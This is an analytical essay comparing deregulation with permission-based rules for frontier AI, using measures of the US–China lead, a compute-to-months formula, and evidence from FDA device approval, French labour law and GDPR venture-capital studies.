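# Deregulation or Permission: Which Better Secures a Lead in Frontier AI?

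## What permission, deregulation and lead mean

Governments that want their companies to stay ahead in artificial intelligence disagree about how rules affect that lead. Some favour deregulation, which means removing AI-specific duties, or refusing to write them, and leaving existing law, the courts and the market to deal with harm. Others favour permission-based regulation, under which a company may not release or sell a product until an authority has approved it. The dispute centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and on the advanced chips that train and run them. It is hard to settle, partly because many kinds of rule lie between the two policies and partly because a country can lead in one respect while trailing in another.

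On 21 May 2026, for example, President Donald Trump postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity a few hours before he was due to sign it. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he said the United States was "leading everybody" and that he did not want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before their public release. Developers would have handed models over between 14 and 90 days before release, and agencies would have used the time to look for risks to critical infrastructure, according to New York Times reporting cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).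 Worry about such risks had grown since April, when the American company Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that finds vulnerabilities in software. That month, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them about the model.

Trump's stated reason may not be the only one. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said that several technology chief executives could not make the ceremony. Trump did issue an order in June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, as Cameron explains in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), but gives the government no authority to block a launch. People well outside his camp also worry about delay. Serena Booth, a computer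 scientist at Brown University who once advised a Democratic-led Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea", but also saw a "potential very large cost to innovation and speed of development". How much a rule would slow development depends on its strength, and whether that matters depends on which lead the government wants to keep.

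### From liability to licence

Rules on AI differ in when the state intervenes and whether it can refuse permission. Liability is the weakest form because it applies only after harm. A company can build and release what it likes, but it pays damages if a court holds it responsible for the result. Ordinary negligence law already applies to some of these harms, so a deregulated AI sector is still subject to law. Legislators can also define a developer's duty more precisely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe how California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue for damages. The bill also required safety plans, so it went beyond pure liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed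 it in September 2024.

The next type is the transparency rule, which requires developers to publish or report safety practices and incidents but gives no authority the power to stop a release. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, are examples. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine frontier AI frameworks, finds that both laws require developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm. S.B. 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

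A mandatory audit adds an outsider who checks the company's work. Illinois has approved S.B. 315, a bill that requires frontier developers to undergo third-party evaluation. Drafts of S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement from both before the final text, in New York after fierce opposition.

Under a notice rule, the government sees a model or information about it before the public does. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to compel companies to share safety test results for models above a certain capability. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, and the framework he postponed in May 2026 was similar but voluntary. Under a notice rule, the company may release the model once the notice period ends, even if officials dislike what they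 saw.

Under a licensing rule, an activity is forbidden until the authority approves it. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat nuclear power as the strictest case, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. The United States has no such system for AI models, though OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. It does have export controls, which bar the sale of a good, software or a model to certain foreign buyers without a licence, and these cover the best AI chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export office began to consider licences case by case for sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). That change opened a market, so a move to licensing can tighten or loosen restrictions, depending on the previous rules.

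This ordering ranks rules by the state's power to prevent a release, not by the burden on developers. A 90-day notice period could hurt a developer more than a licence that officials grant in a week, and the threat of ruinous damages could deter a release that no official would have stopped. A rule's legal label can also mislead. If companies expect punishment for releasing a model against the government's wishes, a voluntary review becomes de facto licensing, meaning that it works like a licence though no law requires one.

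### What the European laws regulate

American politicians often hold up Europe as the warning against permission. Three EU laws usually serve as the evidence, and they regulate different things.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations may do with personal data. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use such data, and people can demand to see, correct and sometimes delete what it holds on them. The company can launch a product without a licence, and must consult a data protection authority first only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce.

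The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission has designated. Since March 2024 they have had to follow rules on how they treat rivals and users. For instance, they may not rank their own services above a competitor's, and they must allow other companies' app stores on their devices. They must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital companies, but they do not need its approval for a new product.

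The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the strongest models must evaluate them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but none of these duties requires them to get an official's consent. The Act comes closest to requiring permission for certain high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems, which must pass a conformity check before sale. An outside body carries out some of these checks.

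So none of the three is a general licensing regime for AI models. The AI Act's requirements for frontier models are roughly at the level of transparency and audit, and CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require a third-party evaluator. (The voluntary Code of Practice that supplements it does, with exceptions.) People who know the European negotiations told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found S.B. 1047 too burdensome, with its shutdown requirement and its duties on operators of computing clusters. The EU's rules are broader, though, covering more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. A study that finds harmful effects from one of these laws is therefore evidence about broad duties on data, platforms or developers, and applying it to licensing requires a further argument.

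### Two meanings of competition policy

The DMA adds a further confusion because "competition policy" has two meanings. In speeches about China, it means policy to outcompete other countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses "competition" this way to describe a contest between the United States and China on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic change. To lawyers, competition policy means antitrust law, which forbids cartels, stops dominant firms from shutting out rivals and lets authorities block mergers. The DMA is closely related to antitrust law.

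The same fact can look good in the first sense and bad in the second. *Geopolitics of AI*, an ongoing data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Someone comparing American assets with Chinese ones would see this as a strength, while an antitrust authority would see five suppliers on whom smaller developers may have to depend. Restraining these companies might reduce America's total computing power, or it might let in a challenger that increases it, and we can't tell which from either meaning of the phrase.

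Safety rules can also affect competition, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules only to companies that spend above a high threshold on AI research, for example $1 billion a year, partly to spare startups and avoid concentrating the market.

### Four measures of a lead

A lead is how far one country's AI sector is ahead of the next. It can be measured by model capability (how well the best models perform), compute (the processing power available to train and run them), private investment in AI companies, or adoption (the share of people or organisations that use AI). Epoch AI publishes estimates of capability and compute, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers investment and adoption. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's compilation from Epoch and Federal Reserve data, gives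 a rougher figure for the EU's share of compute.

| Measure | United States | China | EU or Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability since 2023 | At the frontier throughout | 7 months behind on average | – | Epoch AI |
| Share of AI compute | 72% (since 2022) | About 10% (since 2022) | Under 5% (EU, 2025–26) | Epoch AI; MUFG |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion (Europe) | Stanford HAI |
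| Organisations using AI, 2025 | 90% (North America) | 88% (Greater China) | 91% (Europe) | Stanford HAI |

The capability figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one scale. Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months. By contrast, Lynch (2026) writes in *Inside the AI Index* that China has "nearly erased any U.S. lead", since Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead of its nearest Chinese rival in March 2026.

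The 2.7% gap deserves some suspicion. It comes from scores on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). These scores work like chess ratings. Their zero point is arbitrary, so the difference between two scores is meaningful but the ratio is not. Quartz was also wrong to report the gap as 2.7 percentage points. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400))). That is a narrow gap in everyday appeal, and it is weak evidence about difficult work such as finding software vulnerabilities.

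Counts of notable models give a rough idea of Europe's position. Quartz, drawing on the Stanford report, lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a less reliable summary by Data Party THU, lists one from France. None of these measures covers models that companies keep to themselves, what a model costs to run, or how its developer achieved its results. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones partly through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in the claim, but if it is right, the gap in independent ability is wider than the gap in scores.

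Capability also spreads through open models. A developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone in any country can download and run it, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's servers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It put the gap in scores at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a rise of 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four.

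A lead is hard to measure in months, largely because new models raise scores in jumps. The blogger scaling01 describes three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* An analyst can date the lag from the frontier model that scores just above the laggard, date it from the one just below, or compare smooth curves fitted to both groups. Each method gives a different number of months, so these data can't support an argument that depends on whether a lead is four months or seven.

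Estimates of compute also depend on the method, even though chips are physical objects. The 72% and 10% in the table are based on customs records and domestic production. An earlier count of known computing clusters by Epoch AI, as of May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The American advantage is also recent. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) shows the two countries nearly level in January 2020, at 7.26 for the United States and 7.38 for China on the same scale, with the EU at 0.65.

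Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A national share also doesn't show what the chips are used for. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute does not go to the top frontier laboratories, so a country could add a great deal of compute without training a better model. The American share also depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

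The gap is widest in private investment, where the US total is 23 times China's. US investment also grew fastest, rising 160% compared with 2024, against 32% in China and 7% in Europe. The European total includes $5.9 billion for the United Kingdom, which leaves at most about $15 billion for the EU. A few huge deals dominate these totals. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was nearly twice what all Europe's AI companies raised that year.

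The figure omits government funding and what large technology companies spend on data centres out of their own revenue. Chinese state guidance funds, which invest for profit and for policy, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages under $8 billion a year, and even several times that amount would leave China far behind in money. Public spending elsewhere is smaller. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, and about $3.7 billion in European contracts. Investment is also only an input, and it reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

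Europe has hardly any lead over North America in AI adoption, with 91% of organisations using it compared with 90%. These figures come from a McKinsey survey in which organisations reported on themselves, and a single use in one department was enough to count. Deeper use is rare everywhere. In nearly all business functions, fewer than 10% of organisations used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, at scale. Figures for individuals are less reliable still. Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th in the world, with 28.3% of the population using generative AI, but elsewhere in the same chapter cites a survey figure of 56% for American adults.

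Adoption figures also don't show whose models people use. A German manufacturer that subscribes to ChatGPT adds to European adoption and to American revenue. Among the companies that Stanford HAI charts, OpenAI had reached about $25 billion in annualised revenue by early 2026 and Anthropic $19 billion, while France's Mistral AI had $400 million. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. High adoption of foreign models might satisfy a government that wants its economy to benefit from AI, but not one that fears depending on them.

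### Who holds which position

The Trump administration wants few federal rules, and wants Congress to override state AI laws with a federal one. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump rejected the coordinated slowdown that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported, while Congress remained divided. Anthropic would secure the American lead mainly through tighter export controls, so on chips it favors permission. CSIS would build a federal law on the states' transparency rules. In Europe, Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report warned that the EU was losing ground in innovation, has suggested a pause in the AI Act. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* recounts his proposal but disagrees, arguing that well-designed rules create the trust people need before they will adopt AI.

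## How approval rules cost time and money

An approval rule can shrink a lead in four ways. It delays release, adds costs that are hardest for small companies to bear, gives investors a reason to wait, and creates a regulator that established companies may learn to influence. The best measurements come from industries with a long history of approval rules, especially medical devices.

### Delay

A company earns nothing from a finished product it is not yet allowed to sell. The money it spent on development could have earned a return elsewhere, and economists count that lost return as part of the cost of waiting. Waiting also shortens the time the company has to sell the product before competitors arrive. Young companies must also raise more outside money to survive until the product goes on sale.

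Medical device approval in the US shows how long such waits can be. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I makers generally only have to register their factory, Class II makers usually have to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and Class III makers generally need full approval backed by clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites average costs of $24 million for the Class II procedure, which delays sales by ten months, and $75 million for Class III approval. These figures may be too high because they come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies that reported their own costs.

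*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* puts the median wait for an EU device certificate at 19 to 22 months, based on an industry survey that nobody has independently audited. Steps before the review and the issuing of the certificate afterwards take up a substantial share of that time. A regulator could shorten those steps without weakening the test.

### Fixed costs

Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs a small developer roughly as much as a large one. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, assumes a large developer would spend $25 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $25 billion training budget, but 25% of a $100 million one. A startup facing that cost might stay out of the field or sell itself to a larger company, leaving fewer competitors.

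Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. If the rules covered only companies with research budgets of at least $1 billion, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, the same $25 million would never exceed 2.5% of a covered company's research budget. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

It is harder to spare small companies when a law regulates the uses of AI, because there are so many users. One such bill, HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. Alexander makes the same complaint about Colorado's AI Act of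 2024, which he expects to discourage some schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI at all. Such rules threaten a lead in adoption more than a lead in model capability.

### Uncertainty

An investor who doesn't know whether a regulator will approve a product may prefer to wait, even if the investment looks profitable. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will bring in $250 million if officials approve the model meant to run on it, but nothing if they refuse. With even odds, building now gives an expected profit of $25 million. An investor who waits a year for the decision builds only after an approval, and so has an even chance of making $150 million. At a discount rate of 10%, that chance is worth about $68 million today. Waiting is the better choice here, but not if a rival could take the market in the meantime.

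Companies have an incentive to delay investment when they don't know what a regulator will decide, so a strict rule with published tests could deter less investment than a mild one with unknown tests. Disputing a decision can also be difficult. According to a report from the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation, companies that disagree with FDA reviewers often have to choose between giving in and pursuing a slow, expensive appeal.

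### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. An AI licensing office would be at risk of this because it would depend on developers for much of its information. It would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many people with that expertise work for the developers. Established companies could then press for requirements that they already meet and newcomers do not. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 is equally consistent with this account and with sincere concern about risk.

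The FDA's record on drugs gives the theory only partial support. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a scoping review, describes work by Olson, who found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster for larger companies and for those with more past submissions. That advantage shrank after Congress introduced user fees for drug reviews. Carpenter and his co-authors found that company characteristics had little or no influence, whereas Kim found faster approval for drugs from high-status companies. Even a consistent advantage for experienced companies wouldn't prove capture, since they may write better applications.

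Companies can also lobby for weaker rules. Alexander accuses Nvidia of constantly pressing officials to let it sell advanced chips to China. Regulatory capture is therefore a risk under either policy, and it counts against licensing in particular only if a licensing office is easier to influence than a legislature or a trade department.

### The case against asking permission

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for the opposite approach in his 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to show serious harm. In his view, when governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes never happen. This loss is easy to overlook because the products were never built.

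Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour some regulation of frontier developers, similarly argue that any rule legislators write today about the right way to use AI rests on current assumptions about how schools, banks or hospitals should work, and that the most valuable uses may break with those assumptions.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, applies the argument to frontier models. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an “FDA For AI”*, Londoño (2026) predicts that giving an authority power over releases would lead to regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Officials could punish a company they dislike by delaying its product, and he thinks they would be especially tempted to do so with AI because models produce speech.

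Londoño nevertheless thinks a formal licensing agency would be better than the informal reviews of 2026, which kept one Anthropic model off the market for weeks. An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give reasons that companies can challenge, and answer to Congress. He calls FDA-style licensing deeply flawed and doesn't want it for AI, but he wants Congress to pass a statute with clear limits that covers only significant risks. Much of his objection is thus to unpredictable power, which a government could reduce without giving up review.

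Required testing can create a market as well as delay it, because it reassures buyers. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared the market for stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, in the United States and the EU, where companies faced lighter testing before sale. They estimated that buyers' fear of bad products would shut down the market if regulators required no tests. American requirements were close to the best level in their model, and the EU could have raised the market's total benefit by 20% with more testing. A post on the research in LSE Business Review warns against carelessly extending the findings to other policies. Businesses may need less official reassurance about the quality of AI models than hospitals need about stents, which are hard for a hospital to judge for itself. A business can try out a model in an afternoon, though that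 won't tell it much about rare or hidden failures.

Alexander has a different reply, which is that the safety laws actually under discussion are too cheap to affect a race with China.

### What a cost or a delay does to the lead

Alexander starts from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, which he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. He raises the figure to $25 million because large companies pay higher salaries, and compares it with the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6, then unreleased. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for the outside audits and chip location checks he expects safety advocates to request next.

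To see what 1% or 2% means for a lead, one can convert a ratio of compute into time. Call the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's R, and the factor by which training compute grows each year G. The follower has today what the leader had when the leader's compute was R times smaller, so:

Months of lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G)

Alexander puts US compute at ten times China's. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the lead is 12 × ln(10) / ln(5), or about 17 months. The fivefold rate is an assumption, but it fits his estimate that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which implies that compute grows about three to ten times a year. With the shares of world compute given earlier, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, the ratio R would be 7.2 and the lead just under 15 months.

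If the leader can train a model ten times as large as the follower's, a rule that raises its training costs by 2% reduces that to about 9.8 times and shortens the lead by about five days. Alexander also considers what happens if this estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, and then if ten such rules apply at once.

| Rule | R | Lead if G = 5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17.2 months | – |
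| Adds 2% to training cost | 9.8 | 17.0 months | About 5 days |
| Adds 10% | 9.1 | 16.5 months | About 22 days |
| Ten rules, each adding 10% | 3.9 | 10.1 months | About 7 months |

So a single rule matters only if it is very expensive, but moderately expensive rules could together take away two-fifths of the lead. Under the same formula, chips can matter much more than compliance. Alexander cites an export scenario that would cut R to about 2, leaving a lead of around five months.

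His cost estimates are informal guesses by someone who supports the safety movement. They cover only fairly light rules, mainly disclosure and testing, none of which lets officials stop a release. We can't use them to estimate the burden of a licence, which would probably come mostly from the wait.

A delay affects a developer differently from an expense. Suppose officials take 30 days to review each finished model while the developer trains the next one. Its technical progress doesn't slow down, but customers get each model up to 30 days later. The developer therefore loses up to 30 days of its market lead, the time during which it sells something its rivals can't match. The loss doesn't grow with each model, because every release moves back by the same 30 days.

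If the review also halted work on the next model, the delays would add up. A developer with two models a year would fall 60 days further behind its own schedule every year and lose a seven-month lead in about three and a half years. Whether a rule stops training or only release therefore matters more than whether a review takes 30 days or 40. Even if the rule stopped only release, a developer might slow down if it needed revenue from one model to pay for the next.

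### Why Chinese models are closer than the formula suggests

A 17-month lead is far longer than the one we observe. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The formula leaves out several things that help a follower.

Total national compute is a poor guide to the compute behind a single model. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among competing laboratories. A Chinese laboratory that concentrates its chips on one training run can come much closer to an American rival than the national totals suggest. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag amounts to only about a 2.6-fold difference in compute.

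Training methods also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Alexander thinks most advances in one country quickly spread to the other, or the other steals them. If, for example, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year and the follower learns them at once, the follower's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The lead falls to 12 × ln(10) / ln(15), or about ten months. Distillation could shorten it further. The index omits unreleased models, though, so the gap inside the laboratories may be wider than seven months.

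A 30-day delay matters more when the lead is shorter. It is about 6% of a 17-month lead, 14% of a seven-month lead, and a quarter of the four-month gap at the low end of Epoch AI's range. But if compliance raises training costs by 2%, the time lost is still about five days, because in the formula it depends on how fast compute grows and not on the size of the lead.

The effect of a review on the American lead also depends on why the lag is short. If Chinese developers keep up partly by studying American models after release, a review that delays an American model also delays the Chinese copy. The American company still loses 30 days of sales, but its lead in capability may shrink by much less than 30 days. If Chinese developers keep up by stealing secrets, better security could add more to the lead than testing takes away. Alexander notes that S.B. 53 makes large developers report how they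 protect the trained parameters of unreleased models from theft, and that location checks on chips would make smuggling harder. He concludes that it is uncertain whether safety rules would shorten or lengthen the American lead. They might lengthen it, but a duty to report on security doesn't by itself make a laboratory secure.

### First entrants in medical devices

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016), Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared approval times for the first company to enter a new category of high-risk device with those for the companies that followed. The pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process, which implies a wait of about 21 months for followers and 28 for pioneers. She calculated that the extra wait cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new device to market.

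*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* found that FDA approval times had little to do with technological novelty but fell considerably once the agency published objective guidelines. Stern (2014), an earlier conference version based on approvals from 1977 to 2007, put the reduction for later entrants at about 40%. Much of the delay pioneers face thus seems to come from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how officials will judge it.

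This compares pioneers with followers under the same system, so it can't measure how much innovation the system prevented. First entrants also don't always do worse, since earlier research had found that the first entrants in a class of drugs get through approval faster than later ones. In an online discussion hosted by IGERT (2013), Stern explained that approval therefore lengthens a drug pioneer's time without competitors but shortens a device pioneer's.

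Frontier AI resembles medical devices more than drugs, because products differ widely and officials have no long-settled procedure for judging them. The leading developer would often be the first to submit a model with a new ability, and would have to wait while officials worked out how to test it. Its domestic followers could then copy its successful application, and a Chinese follower selling elsewhere would not need American approval. Published tests would help, but officials would have to keep rewriting them as abilities changed. If approving a pioneering model took 28 months, the wait would use up the whole American lead, whether that lead is seven months or 17.

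Stern's results on small companies are less relevant. In the 2014 version, the share of companies short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The largest AI developers have the money to wait, so they would lose time more than money. But a startup with a new approach might not get as far as applying.

### Devices that the FDA moved to a lighter class

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied what happens when the FDA relaxes its requirements by moving a whole type of device into a lower class. He used difference-in-differences, which estimates a rule's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. He identified 12 types of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the agency had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He compared them with devices with similar histories, devices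 for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. The groups had followed similar trends before the reclassification, which makes it more likely that reclassification caused the later difference.

After the FDA moved types of medical device from Class III to Class II, patents and new device submissions rose by 140% to 315%, depending on the comparison group. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%, from one per device type every ten years to about seven. Companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

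The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because there were only 12 events. In the 2023 version, Rogers reported a 200% increase in patents and a tenfold increase in new entry. The effects are in the same direction in both versions, and the response from small and inexperienced companies is especially large.

Rogers also found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious injuries and deaths after devices moved from Class III to Class II, though his preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. He attributes this fall mainly to liability. Makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules, and they lost this defence when the rules no longer applied. Safety improved most at large companies, which have the most to lose in a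 lawsuit.

A Cato Institute brief on an early version of the study concludes that deregulation can improve safety, speed up innovation and help small companies. The evidence supports this well for mature devices. But Rogers calls approval before sale a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products, and he estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes it less safe unless it has been on the market for at least about 30 years. Frontier models are far younger than that, and developers are still discovering how they fail.

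The effect on innovation would probably also be smaller for frontier AI. Most of the response came from companies that the old rules had kept out, whereas the largest AI developers are already in the market and can hire as many lawyers as they need. The 50% increase among experienced device makers may be a better guide to how they would respond than the 850% increase among novices, though it also followed a move away from a much heavier procedure than any 30-day review.

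The lesson about liability applies better to AI. A large AI developer has assets that a court can seize, so the threat of damages should encourage it to be careful, as it seems to have done for large device makers. That threat weakens if an accident could cost more than the company is worth, because the company couldn't pay the full damages.

### French companies with 49 employees

French labour law makes it possible to test the cost of regulation that involves no approval process. A company that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) asked whether companies avoid innovating to stay below this threshold. Their sample contained 182,347 companies, according to IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*.

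Aghion and colleagues found a sharp fall in the share of innovative companies just below 50 employees. Since companies near the threshold might differ in other ways, the researchers also looked at what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets. Such growth normally leads to more patents, but the effect was much weaker among companies just below the threshold, which seemed to be passing up chances to grow.

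They then used an economic model to estimate the rules' effect on the whole economy. The rules worked like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from companies above the threshold, each of which innovated less because the rules reduced the reward for growing. The 5.7% estimate is less certain than the dip at the threshold because it depends on the model's assumptions.

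The lost patents were all for incremental improvements. Radical innovation didn't fall, apparently because companies cross the threshold only for inventions large enough to justify the cost. If that held for AI, a modest burden might reduce minor updates but not major advances. But Griffith and Macartney, whose work Aghion and colleagues discuss, compared multinational companies' subsidiaries across countries and found that employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

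OpenAI and Google are much too large to avoid a works council by staying under 50 employees, so the dip has no direct equivalent among the largest developers. The tax-like effect on companies above the threshold is more relevant, since complying with an AI law would also be a continuing cost. That effect would matter less if these companies do research more out of fear of losing to a rival than to earn the last few per cent of profit.

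The dip could reappear among their challengers, because AI laws have thresholds too. S.B. 53's revenue threshold is $500 million, not far above what Mistral AI earns. A company of that size would hardly give up growth just to avoid publishing a safety plan, but it might if crossing the threshold meant needing a licence for every model. Thresholds based on compute are easier to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just below the limit, and regulators to respond by auditing how companies train them.

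## What the GDPR did to investment and new products

Most of the GDPR's duties have no size threshold like the ones in French labour law and S.B. 53, so they apply to a two-person startup as well as to Google. The law took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018, so economists can compare the months before and after. Most have found that young companies raised less money or launched fewer products. The size and duration of the loss are much less certain.

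### How the duties reach a young company

The GDPR recognises six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent has changed apps and websites most visibly, because a company that relies on it must ask people about each specific purpose and let them withdraw consent. A company can instead rely on "legitimate interest" if it needs the data for a genuine aim and people's rights don't outweigh that aim. Under either ground, it must keep records, collect no more data than it needs, report breaches to the regulator, and respond within a month when people exercise their rights over their data.

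The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*. For OpenAI, that would be about $1 billion, based on its revenue in early 2026. For a startup with annual revenue of €5 million, it would be €20 million, or four years' revenue. Regulators can impose much smaller fines, but an investor deciding whether to back the startup has to allow for the maximum.

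The duties can also reduce a company's revenue. A free app that depends on targeted advertising earns less if its users refuse consent, and a company that needs permission to contact people will find fewer customers. A former member of the European Parliament who writes the blog Silicon Continent spoke to a small Spanish company whose contact database shrank from 300,000 firms to 15,000 on the day the GDPR took effect.

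The GDPR also created uncertainty. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that the courts had not yet tested many of the law's principles, so a startup couldn't be sure whether it needed consent or could rely on legitimate interest. Many startups also depended on large platforms, which announced their compliance plans only around the day the law took effect and sometimes revised them later. An investor in California would find all this harder to judge than one in Berlin.

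The law could also increase demand if people are more willing to try an unfamiliar product when they believe the law protects their data. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether young companies gained or lost overall.

### Venture capital deals

The most quoted estimates come from two related projects, each with two versions. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare deals in 24 EU countries with deals in the United States. A version with more data appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2021. The second project asks whether American investors in particular withdrew from Europe. Its current version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) has the same title as the June 2025 version but has changed a great deal. It uses a different comparison, and Yongjang Kyle Seo has replaced Jia as a coauthor.

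| Version | Period | Comparison | Change after May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018 | July 2017 to September 2018 | EU and US ventures | Weekly deals down 17.6%; average deal size down 39.6% |
| The same authors, 2021 | More than two years before, almost a year after | EU ventures with US ones, and with the rest of the world | Monthly deals down 26.1% against the US and 34.2% against the rest of the world |
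| Jia, Jin and colleagues, June 2025 | 2014 to 2019 | EU and US ventures, by home of the investor | Monthly EU deals led by US investors down 20.6%, amounts down 13.2% |
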